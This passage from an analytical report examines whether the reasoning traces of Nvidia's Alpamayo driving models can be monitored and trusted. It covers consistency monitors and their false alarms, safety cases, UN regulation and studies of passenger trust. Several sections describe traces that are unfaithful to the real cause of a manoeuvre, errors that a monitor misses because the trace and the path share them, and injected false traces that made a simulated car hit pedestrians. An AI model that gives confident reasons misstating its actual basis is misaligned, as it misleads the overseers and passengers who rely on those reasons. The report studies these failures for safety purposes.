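| Positions only, Qwen | 22 | 28 | 27.2 s |
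| Positions only, DeepSeek | 19 | 16 | 2.91 s |
| Positions only, Opus | 18 | 15 | Not timed |
| Positions only, Jev | 21 | 28 | 0.093 s |
| Lane-aware, Qwen | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware, Opus | 21 | 4 | Not timed |
| Lane-aware, Jev | 23 | 22 | 0.102 s |

The lane information helped every judge, mostly by preventing false alarms on bends. In one case, Alpamayo's trace described a nudge to the left because of a rubbish bin, but the car's path ended 6.58 metres to the right of its starting direction because the road bent right. Relative to the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched the trace.

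The judges also made mistakes that a map can't fix. Qwen rejected a trace about stopping, because the car was still creeping at a few centimetres per second. It rejected another about keeping distance, because the car sped up from 9.26 to 10.21 metres per second, although the annotators considered the plan consistent and safe. The judge had no information about the gap to the vehicle ahead, so it had to infer this from the car's own speed.

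The rules did worst, though they may differ from Nvidia's original rules. The comparison also puts them at a slight disadvantage, because Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on the consistency reward and its remaining mismatches may be mainly ones that such rules miss.

The results of other rule-based checks depend heavily on the exact rule. Mayumu and colleagues found that when Alpamayo 1's trace included a planned stop, the path failed their test 37.9% of the time. The test required the car to be almost stationary at the end of the path, so a car that stopped at a sign and set off again would fail. Their rules passed every nudge, whereas the KAIST test of left and right found a match with Alpamayo 1's traces only about half the time.

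Timing affects a simple speed check even more. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace matched its path in 96% of cases when a car blocking the lane was over 20 metres away, but in only 13% between 10 and 20 metres. By their account, the mismatch was harmless because the car had already slowed to a crawl when the model was still writing that it should slow down. A monitor that flagged these mismatches would raise most of its alarms while the car was approaching an obstacle correctly.

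Most of the judges are too slow to use in a car. Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 52 metres before DeepSeek returns a verdict and more than 400 before Qwen does. Only Jev nearly keeps up, but it raised more than five times as many false alarms as Opus. Jev's time includes connecting to a remote server, which a safety system should not depend on, but excludes preparing the map data.

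One way to combine speed and accuracy is to accept a fast judge's confident verdicts and pass the doubtful ones to a stronger judge. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that, in tests unrelated to driving, this method kept 99% of the stronger judge's accuracy at lower cost. It would suit a search through recorded drives, but in a moving car the stronger judge's answer would still come too late.

### Which bad plans the monitor can catch

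The check can be correct about the words and the path without helping an engineer detect danger. The table shows the four combinations, using a pedestrian on a crossing as the example. The counts are from Yu and colleagues' 150 pairs, and "right" means reliable for a trace and safe for a path.

| Trace | Path | Example | Pairs | Would a working consistency monitor raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
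| Right | Right | The model writes "yield to the pedestrian" and brakes | 91 | Usually not, though 19 of these paths departed from the words harmlessly |
| Right | Wrong | The model writes "yield to the pedestrian" and keeps its speed | 9 | Yes, in the 7 pairs where words and path disagreed |
| Wrong | Right | The model writes "the road is clear" and brakes | 42 | Yes in this example, although the driving is fine |
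| Wrong | Wrong | The model writes "the road is clear" and keeps its speed | 8 | No, because words and path agree |

When the trace is reliable, a path that is inconsistent with it is more likely to be unsafe. Of the 26 inconsistent paths, 7 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 consistent ones (3%). Those 2 show that a path can be consistent with a good trace and still be unsafe. "Nudge left" doesn't specify how much room to leave, so a car can nudge left and still scrape something.

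Of the 150 pairs, 17 had unsafe paths. Even a perfect monitor would catch 7 of these 17 (41%) if it checked only traces that people had judged reliable. If it also checked unreliable traces, it might catch some of the 8 unsafe paths paired with them, when the trace and the path happened to disagree. The researchers evaluated consistency only for reliable traces, so they didn't measure how many. Human annotators filtered out the unreliable traces, and no published monitor yet does this during a drive.

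The case in the last row of the table is the most dangerous, and it is hard to avoid because Alpamayo writes its trace and plans its path from the same camera images. If the model misses a pedestrian in dark clothes in the shadows, it may write that the road is clear and plan to drive on, so that the trace matches the plan because both contain the same error.

A wrong trace can also cause the wrong path. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Alpamayo 1.5 false traces describing the road as clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three of four. Without the false trace, it always stopped. A consistency monitor would presumably have missed those seven crashes, because the car's path matched the trace. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false trace had no effect.

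When the path follows the words more closely, the trace explains the driving better, but fewer errors show up as a mismatch between the two. To catch an error that appears in both, developers need information from outside the model, such as a radar reading or the object list from a separate perception program. A critic like Pinocchio, which also compares the text with the image, might help, but it could miss the same dark figure in the same picture.

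### Watching for a trace that changes

Another kind of alarm goes off when the trace's wording changes, whether or not it matches the path. It could catch some errors that appear in both the trace and the path. In one test by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, noise in the images changed Alpamayo 1's trace from keeping distance behind a vehicle to driving on because nothing needed attention. That change is suspicious even though the new trace might well match the new path.

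A plan counted as unsafe if noise, fog or a change in brightness moved the path more than 5 metres from the one planned on clean images. Across all eight kinds of disturbance, the trace changed for 64.7% of unsafe plans and 10.2% of the others. When the trace changed, the plan was unsafe 83% of the time.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 44% of all the disturbed plans counted as unsafe. The 5 metres are also not an average distance. By the formula in the paper, they are the length of the whole list of 64 differences, which for an even shift works out at:

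5 m / √64 ≈ 0.63 m per point

A shift of 63 centimetres could be dangerous beside a cyclist but trivial on an empty road. The researchers write that such deviations are enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but a threshold this low does not support that claim.

The alarm worked worst under the heaviest image noise, where it went off in 27% of the cases that counted as safe and missed more than a third of the unsafe ones. The model's traces still described a clear lane in fluent sentences, with no sign of doubt. Mayumu and colleagues similarly found that after they blurred and partly covered the front camera's images, the path changed while the trace stayed the same in 38 of 265 cases. They call these silent failures, though they did not check whether the new paths were dangerous.

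A car on the road also has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare it with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj say they have not built a monitor that could run in a car, and suggest comparing traces from one moment to the next. But the wording often changes with the random seed alone, so a developer would have to fix the seed or compare meanings. The developer would still need to distinguish suspicious changes in the trace from those caused by real events, such as a traffic light turning green.

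### How many alarms would be false

Yu and colleagues compared their consistency monitors with two simple safety monitors that don't use the trace. One reacts to unusual camera images and the other to road users within two seconds of the car. At best, the first caught 3 of the 9 unsafe paths that came with reliable traces, and the second caught 4. The lane-aware consistency monitor with Opus caught 7, but it also raised false alarms on 18 of the 91 safe paths. It caught 7 of the 15 unsafe plans in a separate set from hazardous scenes.

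Those are respectable results for a test in which 9% of the paths were unsafe. On the road, bad plans are much rarer. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 is unsafe, that the car makes 10 plans a second, and that the monitor performs as it did in the study. An hour of driving then contains 36,000 plans:

unsafe plans caught: 3.6 × 7/9 ≈ 2.8

false alarms: 35,996 × 18/91 ≈ 7,120

Only about one alarm in 2,500 would be real. If each alarm made the car brake, the monitor would cause far more danger than it prevented. Jev, the only judge fast enough to try this, would produce roughly twice as many false alarms.

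The calculation's assumptions could make its estimate of false alarms too high or too low. Routine driving should produce fewer false alarms than scenes chosen for variety, and alarms would come in bursts because consecutive plans are nearly the same. However, the calculation also assumes that someone has already removed the unreliable traces.

With Qwen as the judge, waiting for two alarms in a row reduced false alarms from 16 to 2 among 67 consistent pairs, but the monitor then caught only 15 of 25 mismatches instead of 22. Two in 67 is still more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. A test of this size also couldn't show that a monitor was good enough. Even if the monitor had raised no false alarms on 91 safe paths, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

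The same monitor looks much more useful for reviewing plans offline. An alarm multiplies the odds that a plan is unsafe by about four (7/9 divided by 18/91), however rare unsafe plans are. A reviewer who watched 100 flagged plans from a set like this one would find about 28 unsafe ones, compared with 9 in a random selection. The other 72 would be false alarms, but they wouldn't make a car brake, and the judge could take half a minute over each plan.

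## Can the traces count as evidence that a car is safe?

Reviewing flagged plans can help a company improve its car, but the company must also convince regulators that the car is safe enough to use. It usually does so with a safety case, which Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, describes as a "structured argument, supported by evidence" that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Nvidia in effect offers the traces as part of that evidence when it says they make decisions auditable for safety validation.

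### How companies argue that a car is safe

Test driving alone can't settle the matter. In the United States, roughly one person dies on the roads for every 160 million kilometres driven. If a test fleet drives n kilometres without a death, the company can be 95% confident that the death rate per kilometre is no higher than about:

3 / n

The company's cars would need to drive about 480 million kilometres without a death to show in this way that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A major software update could then reset the count to zero.

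Companies therefore also use hazard analysis to argue that a car is safe. Engineers list what the system is supposed to do, ask how each function could fail in each driving situation, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They set safety goals to address the worst combinations, and each goal needs evidence. Simulation provides evidence about dangerous or rare situations, test tracks help engineers check the simulation, and driving on public roads reveals situations that nobody had thought of.

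*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) applies this process to SimLingo, a driving model that also comments on what it is doing. The paper lists five functions, including processing camera images, rejecting dangerous instructions and providing commentary, and considers failures in nine situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. In this scheme, commentary is a function the system must perform properly, so it needs its own supporting evidence before anyone can use it as evidence for something else.

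Four standards guide most of this work. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a working camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 extends safety engineering to the AI components of road vehicles, including their training data. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for a vehicle without a human driver should address. None of the four requires a car to write reasons for its manoeuvres.

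### What regulators require

The United Nations adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are not yet in force, but a UN official expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. They cover systems that perform the whole driving task, so they don't apply to systems that a driver must supervise, like the one in the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

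The rules rely heavily on the safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with requiring every car to reach a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the main duties: a safety management system, tests in simulation and on tracks and roads, a documented safety case, and monitoring after launch. Manufacturers must also fit a data storage system, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

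The recorder is the part closest to an explanation. A May 2026 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposed storing camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs also notes that the European Commission and three governments had submitted wording in February on recording "detected objects". An investigator could use a list of detected objects to check whether the software had found the pedestrian, but not whether the pedestrian affected the car's path. An end-to-end model may not produce such a list.

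None of these published accounts mentions a duty to record reasons in words. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the rules "technology neutral", so a manufacturer can presumably submit traces as evidence. It is unclear how much weight they would carry. Officials were still drafting guidance on evidence in the spring and planned to discuss a revised version in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

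The rules reach national law by two routes. Countries in a 1958 agreement recognise one another's approvals, and the EU builds regulations made under it into its own approval system (European Commission, 2025). The EU has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and its AI Act leaves vehicles largely to such laws. The United States belongs only to a separate agreement, under which a country that votes for a rule must consider adopting it but may decline. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Since 2021 the federal road-safety agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, but those reports cover what happened on the road, not any reasoning traces the software produced.

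### The second set of software in the Mercedes

Halos is Nvidia's name for the safety hardware, software and tools it offers from the data centre to the car. In *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Safety* (2026), Nvidia promises to build "safety and explainability" into AI driving software. In its announcement for the CLA, Nvidia says that an end-to-end AI system does the core driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" built on Halos adds redundancy and guardrails.

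Huang described the same arrangement in January. According to Rev's transcript, he said the two sets of software are "mirroring each other" and that the conventional one had taken six or seven years to build. A "policy and safety evaluator" decides which one drives. Alpamayo keeps control if the evaluator is "very confident and can reason about driving very safely", and otherwise the car goes back to "a simpler, safer guardrail system".

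Huang did not say that the evaluator reads Alpamayo's traces, though the word "reason" in that passage might suggest it. He used the phrase "fully traceable" to describe the conventional software, not the reasoning traces. In safety engineering, it means that engineers can follow a behaviour back through the code to a written requirement. Huang also said that every line of code in the car was safety certified. That may be true, but a learned model's behaviour depends mostly on its billions of weights, which nobody can inspect line by line.

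*NVIDIA's L2++ to L4 strategy*, a blog post by the software supplier Spyrosoft, describes the handover slightly differently. In its account, both systems propose a trajectory, an arbiter picks the safer and more comfortable one, and a mathematical rule called the Safety Force Field sets an outer limit. Such an arbiter compares trajectories and doesn't need the reasoning trace.

No public description of Halos or the CLA includes a check that relies on traces. Such a check may exist, since Nvidia has not published the evaluator's design, but *Alpamayo-R1* mentions cross-checks of this kind only as a potential use. Nvidia bases its argument for the car's safety on the supervising driver, redundant sensors and the conventional software, so the argument would be just as strong if the driving model wrote no traces.

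Outside developers have made similar choices. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry to a driving contest that Nvidia runs in its AlpaSim simulator. The team found that in most of its at-fault collisions, the planned path had failed to brake for a slow or stationary vehicle ahead. The team added a separate object detector that triggers emergency braking. The detector can also make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones as the planner, whereas a trace comes from the same model that failed to brake.

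### How much the reasoning improves the driving

Nvidia can also argue that the traces make the car safer by improving its driving. *Alpamayo-R1* provides the main evidence, comparing a model trained with traces against one trained on trajectories alone. The last two rows of the table give the average distance between incidents. The at-fault figure includes only close encounters for which the model's own car was responsible.

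| Measure | Trajectories only | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| minADE₆ on difficult clips | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
| Runs that left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Runs with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between incidents | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| Distance between at-fault incidents | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

The first row has the strongest support. Nvidia published no margins of error for the 12% gain, so its size is uncertain. But the model with traces also had the lowest error in all three comparisons on ordinary clips, which would be surprising if the traces made no difference.

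The off-road result is promising but not firm. Nvidia does not explain its margins. If they are standard deviations for repeated measurements, the gap compares with the combined margin like this:

(17 − 11) / √(3² + 2²) ≈ 1.7

A gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The margins may also leave out the luck of which scenes Nvidia picked. The results amount to about 13 runs off the road against 8 in 75 scenes. If two equally good models were each tested on a separate set of 75 scenes, a gap of that size would appear more than a quarter of the time. Both models drove the same scenes, which makes the comparison fairer, but Nvidia doesn't report the results scene by scene.

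The close-encounter rates are not evidence of improvement. The rate fell from four per cent of 75 runs to three per cent, or from three runs to about two, so the "25% reduction" in the paper's abstract is a difference of one run. The distance between at-fault incidents, arguably the most relevant figure for a safety case, was practically the same for both models.

The simulated driving consists of 75 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 25 minutes for one pass through the set. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. Nvidia excluded incidents in which the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable there. This is sensible for a research comparison, but it may remove some of the worst driving from the figures.

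*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a paper on a competing driving model, reports much worse results than Nvidia's from a new run of both Alpamayo models in AlpaSim. Alpamayo 1.5 had a close encounter in 37% of runs and was at fault in 11%. These figures don't contradict Nvidia's, because the models and test conditions differed. But they show that a close-encounter rate means little in a safety case unless the case also specifies the scenes and how close encounters are counted.

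Nvidia also trained models on meta-actions in place of full traces. These labels describe simple motions, such as slowing gently or steering left, rather than intentions like 2 Super's "yield". On the difficult clips, training on them reduced the error from 0.994 to 0.928 metres:

(0.994 − 0.928) / (0.994 − 0.868) ≈ 52%

About half of the improvement came with labels that describe the car's motion but give no cause. On ordinary clips, the labels achieved 72% of the gain for a model with three billion parameters, about a third for a smaller model that also received route directions, and none for the smaller model without directions. The full traces always did better than the labels, so naming causes may well have helped in training, but the headline figure of 12% doesn't measure how much it helped.

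### A small model that uses no language

In November 2026, the research group KE:SAI released a driving model with 68 million parameters. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 150 times as many. The group's paper, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), reports that the model outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in Nvidia's own simulator. The model receives two images from the front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, up to three points on the route ahead, and it does not take in or produce any language.

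KE:SAI trained the model in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1. The group focused on discouraging two shortcuts that driving models tend to learn. One is to steer towards the next route point even when it is off the road. The other is to keep the current speed, which is usually right in recorded driving but makes the car brake too late when the vehicle ahead slows down. KE:SAI therefore trained the network to interpret the images first and added the speed and route points only later.

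The comparison may have favoured the small model, whose training data included about seven hours of scenes made for AlpaSim. Alpamayo may not have been trained on the simulator's artificial images. A better score in AlpaSim also doesn't show that the small model would drive better on real roads or in situations unlike its training data, where Nvidia expects reasoning to matter most. And a version of Alpamayo without language might still drive worse than the original.

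The result does establish that a model can do well in this simulator without producing any reasons. Good scores there therefore can't show that a model reached its plans by reasoning, let alone that it reported its reasoning correctly.

Driving scores don't measure whether the traces are accurate. If an engineer let Alpamayo plan every path as usual and then replaced "pedestrian" with "parked van" in all the stored traces, every explanation about a pedestrian would be wrong, but the driving scores would stay the same. Nvidia also treats driving and reasoning as separate achievements, with one contest for driving in simulation and another for reasoning in language.

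### A safety argument with a trace in it

A small piece of a safety case shows what a trace would have to contribute. Imagine that a company wants to argue the following:

- **Goal:** In daylight, on city streets with a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, the car gives way to pedestrians at crossings.
- **Argument:** The model brakes because it detects the pedestrian, so it will do the same at crossings where nobody has tested it.
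- **Evidence:** On 1,000 recorded approaches to an occupied crossing, the model wrote "yield to the pedestrian" and planned to brake in time.

This looks persuasive, but the path from the evidence to the goal has six steps.

| Step | What the company must show | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model in the car wrote the trace | Software records |
| 2 | The pedestrian was there | Camera images, checked by people |
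| 3 | The pedestrian caused the braking | Removing the pedestrian from the images |
| 4 | The model will respond in the same way elsewhere | Pedestrians in new places, clothes and light |
| 5 | The car brakes early and hard enough | Closed-loop simulation and track tests |
| 6 | Failures are rare enough | A large number of varied approaches |

Step 1 fails if the car runs a smaller student model and the traces come from its teacher. Step 2 is easy to check against the images, but the trace adds nothing after that check. Steps 5 and 6 concern what the car does. Even after 1,000 successful approaches, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, by the same rule as for the test fleet. At that rate, a car that met ten pedestrians a day at crossings would fail about once a month.

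The remaining steps, 3 and 4, require the company to know why the model braked. If it brakes for the white stripes, the 1,000 successes are weak evidence that it will brake for a person who crosses between parked cars. A true reason would justify extending the results to untested places, but the traces are weakest here, since experiments have found cases in which Alpamayo's path barely changed after the object named in its trace was removed.

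The value of a trace for step 3 depends on how much more often the model would write it if it were true:

new odds = old odds × P(trace | brakes for people) / P(trace | brakes for stripes)

Suppose the company is 80% sure, or has odds of 4 to 1, that the model brakes for people rather than for the stripes of the crossing. A model trained on good labels will usually write "pedestrian" at an occupied crossing in either case, say 98% of the time if it brakes for people and 95% if it brakes for stripes. These numbers are invented, but the small gap between them is realistic, because training rewards the same word in both cases. One such trace raises the odds from 4 to 4.13, which makes the company 80.5% sure. Another 999 traces wouldn't each raise the odds by as much, because one habit of wording could produce them all.

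An unexpected trace can be much more informative. If the model would write "slow for the stripes" 2% of the time when it brakes for stripes and only 0.1% when it brakes for people, a single such trace would reduce the company's confidence from 80% to about 17%. A safety team ought therefore to be most interested in the traces that don't fit its argument. It would be a mistake for the company to count the expected traces as support and dismiss the unexpected ones as bad wording.

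The same effort would be better spent testing how the pedestrian affects the car's driving. Uber's researchers placed pedestrians on a simulated road, and Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for them when it generated its own traces. This result directly supports steps 3 and 5, at least in the simulator, without requiring anyone to trust a trace.

Uber's tests also revealed a new hazard. The car hit pedestrians when false traces described the road as clear, so a company that uses Alpamayo should list the trace as a possible cause of accidents in its hazard analysis. In the method of Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, the function would be writing a reason, the failure would be falsely reporting a clear road, and the situation would be a pedestrian near the kerb. The safety case would need evidence that such false reports are rare or that another system catches them.

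### Where the traces can help

Safety engineers have reasons to be strict about evidence from learned systems. "You can't just assume this stuff is going to work," Koopman says in Automotive IQ's *Intelligently developing and testing the AI safety case*. In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Koopman questions even the usual definition of a safety case, because it presumes a known operating environment, while real streets change and contain unexpected obstacles and vehicle types. Koopman's examples include a crash into an articulated bus. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues are more conservative in *The Safety of Autonomy*, arguing that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods where machine learning handles perception and decisions.

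Some researchers view written reasoning more favourably. The survey *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* counts chain of thought among the safety guardrails for VLAs, as a way to keep a model's logic in line with driving regulations. A program could search a trace for a plan that breaks the law, such as overtaking across a solid line. It would also have to check the trajectory, because the path can be unlawful even when the trace describes a lawful plan.

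The strongest argument for the traces is that they can help engineers build and challenge the safety case. Hazard analysis starts from a list that engineers write, and Koopman argues that such lists are always incomplete. A fleet's traces could suggest additions. If a model's traces repeatedly describe two vehicles where there is one long bus, or give "debris" as the reason for slowing when it is steam from a manhole, an engineer can watch the clips and add a hazard. The traces don't need to be faithful for this, just as they don't for any other search through recorded drives.

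Traces could also help a company find gaps in its testing. Nvidia's format has 15 driving decisions and about seven kinds of cause, which makes about 105 combinations, though some make no sense. A company could use the traces to sort its test scenes into this grid and look for empty cells. It might find hundreds of scenes where the car yields to pedestrians and none where it yields because of construction work. But a trace that mentions a pedestrian who wasn't there can make an empty cell look full, so someone should watch at least a few clips from each cell before the company claims to have covered it.

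Traces would be a useful addition to the car's recorder because, after a crash, they would give investigators a timed record of what the model wrote before the impact. If the model wrote "the road is clear" until half a second before a collision with a cyclist, investigators would have good reason to examine its perception first. At ten plans a second and about 80 characters per trace, 14 seconds of traces would fill only around 11 kilobytes, far less than a single camera image.

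The trace would still be only a lead. To test it by erasing the cyclist from the images, investigators would first have to reproduce the original plan. The car would therefore have to store the images, its recent motion, the exact model version and the random seed as well as the trace.

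## Do explanations give passengers the right amount of trust?

A crash investigator can spend weeks testing a trace, but a passenger has only a few seconds and the view through the windows to judge it. An explanation that makes the passenger trust the car more doesn't always help, because people can trust a car too much. The survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses the term "trust calibration" for adjusting trust to match what a system can do.

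One way to measure this is to compare how often people rely on the car when its plan is sound and when it is bad:

well-placed trust = P(rely | sound plan) − P(rely | bad plan)

Suppose that, without explanations, passengers would leave the car in control for 60% of sound plans and 60% of bad ones. If a friendly voice raises both figures to 80%, passengers trust the car more but are no better at telling sound plans from bad ones, and more bad plans go ahead. A display that raised the figure to 80% for sound plans and cut it to 30% for bad ones would be far more valuable. But because bad plans are rare, a questionnaire about overall trust would give nearly the same result for the voice and the display.

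Passengers could realistically trust a spoken explanation too much, because language models can write fluent reasons for bad plans as well as good ones. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested 12 vision-language models on driving questions with clean images, damaged images and no images at all. The models often gave plausible answers drawn from general knowledge or hints in the text, especially when the images were poor or missing. A passenger could therefore hear an equally confident reason in fog and on a clear day. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of models like Alpamayo, warns that a model may justify a wrong decision with "a confident but spurious narrative".

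### Early simulator experiments

In *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students steered a simulated car along a 12-kilometre course. The car braked by itself for hazards such as jaywalkers. Just before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both pieces of information in one sentence, and the fourth heard nothing.

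Students who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. The researchers suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" encouraged students to leave the responsibility to the car. Hearing a reason also made students rate the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable. The combined message led to the safest driving but made students feel worst, perhaps because it gave them too much to take in. Alpamayo's trace "Nudge left due to the stopped truck" also combines an action with a reason.

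The driving result is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared six measures, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed between the groups. A difference that strong would appear by chance in at least one of six unrelated measures about 6% of the time.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested the timing of explanations with 32 people in another simulator. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained its actions before taking them, but their anxiety and mental workload did not change.

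The messages in Koo and colleagues' experiment were always true, because the researchers wrote them for obstacles they had placed on the course. The experiment is good evidence that a short, true reason can help a driver, but it didn't test what happens when a model writes the reason and gets it wrong.

### Reasons written by language models

*What's Happening* (2025) describes a passenger display that uses a language model to explain the car's actions in speech, text and pictures. In its user study, trust rose by over 30% in ordinary driving and by over 8% on average across ordinary driving, poor visibility and emergency braking. If the 8% is a simple average, trust did not rise on average in the other two conditions, although the paper reports an increase in all three. Either way, the gain was largest in ordinary driving, where passengers least need help judging the car.

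*UniDrive* (2026) presents a model that describes risks in driving video. Researchers asked 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 to choose between explanations from different models. The drivers clearly preferred UniDrive's more detailed explanations, which the paper calls "a crucial step towards building human-AI trust". However, a preference between texts measures their plausibility, and none of the drivers had to decide whether to leave a car in control.

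### When the explanation is wrong

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of these experiments on wrong explanations. It showed 232 people videos from the CARLA simulator of scenes such as a car slowing for a pedestrian. Each participant saw nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation. In the accurate version, the car's voice and dashboard gave the message "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the wrong reason, replacing "pedestrian" with "cyclist". The third gave the wrong action as well: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

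| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

People thought less of the same driving when a single noun in the explanation was wrong. Their confidence fell further when the wrongly stated action would have caused an accident.

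This reaction might be sensible on a real road, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make worse mistakes later. It also suggests that passengers would trust Alpamayo less when its words didn't match its path, at least when they noticed. But the experiment made errors unusually easy to notice, because people saw the same scene several times with different explanations. It also had no version without an explanation, so the results can't show whether even an accurate explanation is better than none.

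The more serious limit is that every error was visible in the video. Suppose a car brakes for the white stripes of a crossing but says it is braking for a pedestrian, who really is there. Kaufman and colleagues' participants would have had no reason to object, because the explanation fits the scene. The experiment shows that people respond badly to inaccurate explanations, but it provides no evidence that they can detect unfaithful ones, and it is hard to see how they could from a passenger seat.

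Research on other kinds of AI gives some reason for concern. Kaufman and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. Kaufman and colleagues also report that studies disagree about whether explanations reduce overreliance or increase it.

Vague wording can hide errors as well. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), 39 people took three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the spoken explanations used only general terms, such as "vehicle" for anything from a bicycle to a van. On the other two, they were specific but included mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. One of these rides had a mistake in 1 of 22 explanations, and the other in 12 of 24. The car drove safely every time. Passengers rated their feelings from 1 to 7 and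 pressed a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Ride | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but the difference from the mostly correct ride was only 0.04 points and not statistically significant. Passengers felt about as safe when vague explanations hid the car's mistakes as when the car made almost none. A manufacturer that wanted calm passengers could therefore use vague explanations without improving the perception system.

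Some participants judged the explanations separately from the driving. One wrote that the false explanations caused slight anxiety and a wish to take over, but added, "nevertheless, I felt safe in the vehicle".

The car never drove badly in either experiment, so they test only whether people rely on a sound plan and can't measure well-placed trust as defined above. An experiment that measures it would also have to include bad plans, and people would have to decide whether to intervene before they find out whether the plan is sound.

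### A display that revealed bad driving

The best evidence that an explanation can improve a driver's judgement comes from real cars, though not from Alpamayo. In September 2026, researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional published a method called CW-Net in *Nature*. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) explains that CW-Net translates the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and that the final decision depends only on those concepts. CW-Net therefore comes close to the strict standard of faithfulness that Alpamayo's design doesn't guarantee. On driving benchmarks, it performed within 1% of leading planners.

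On one test drive, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. An observer labelling that clip the way Nvidia labels its training data would probably have made the same mistake as the driver and recorded the cone as the cause.

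In another test, the car stopped correctly for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decision on the cyclist. The safety driver became more cautious, and later analysis showed that this was right because a backup system had done the braking. An explanation sometimes needs to reduce trust in driving that looks fine, as this one did. In the same scene, a model trained on plausible labels could easily have written "stop for the cyclist" and reassured the driver.

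The method's developers chose these two episodes, but there are also broader results. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) reports that the display helped safety drivers on a private track predict the car's behaviour more accurately, and that a larger simulation study with non-experts gave similar results. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* adds, from the researchers' own material, that the method sometimes identifies the wrong concept, that the tests covered few situations and one type of planner, and that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display.

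CW-Net supports the view that explanations help people understand a car and know when to step in. But its explanations are part of the decision by design, so the result doesn't apply to a sentence that need not affect the planner's output.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people see Alpamayo's traces and decide whether to rely on the car. The 150 plans that Yu and colleagues labelled do allow a rough estimate of what an ideal reader could gain. Suppose this reader relied on the car whenever the trace gave good reasons for a safe manoeuvre, and doubted it otherwise. The reader would have relied on 91 of the 133 safe paths and 9 of the 17 unsafe ones:

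91/133 − 9/17 ≈ 68% − 53% ≈ 15 percentage points

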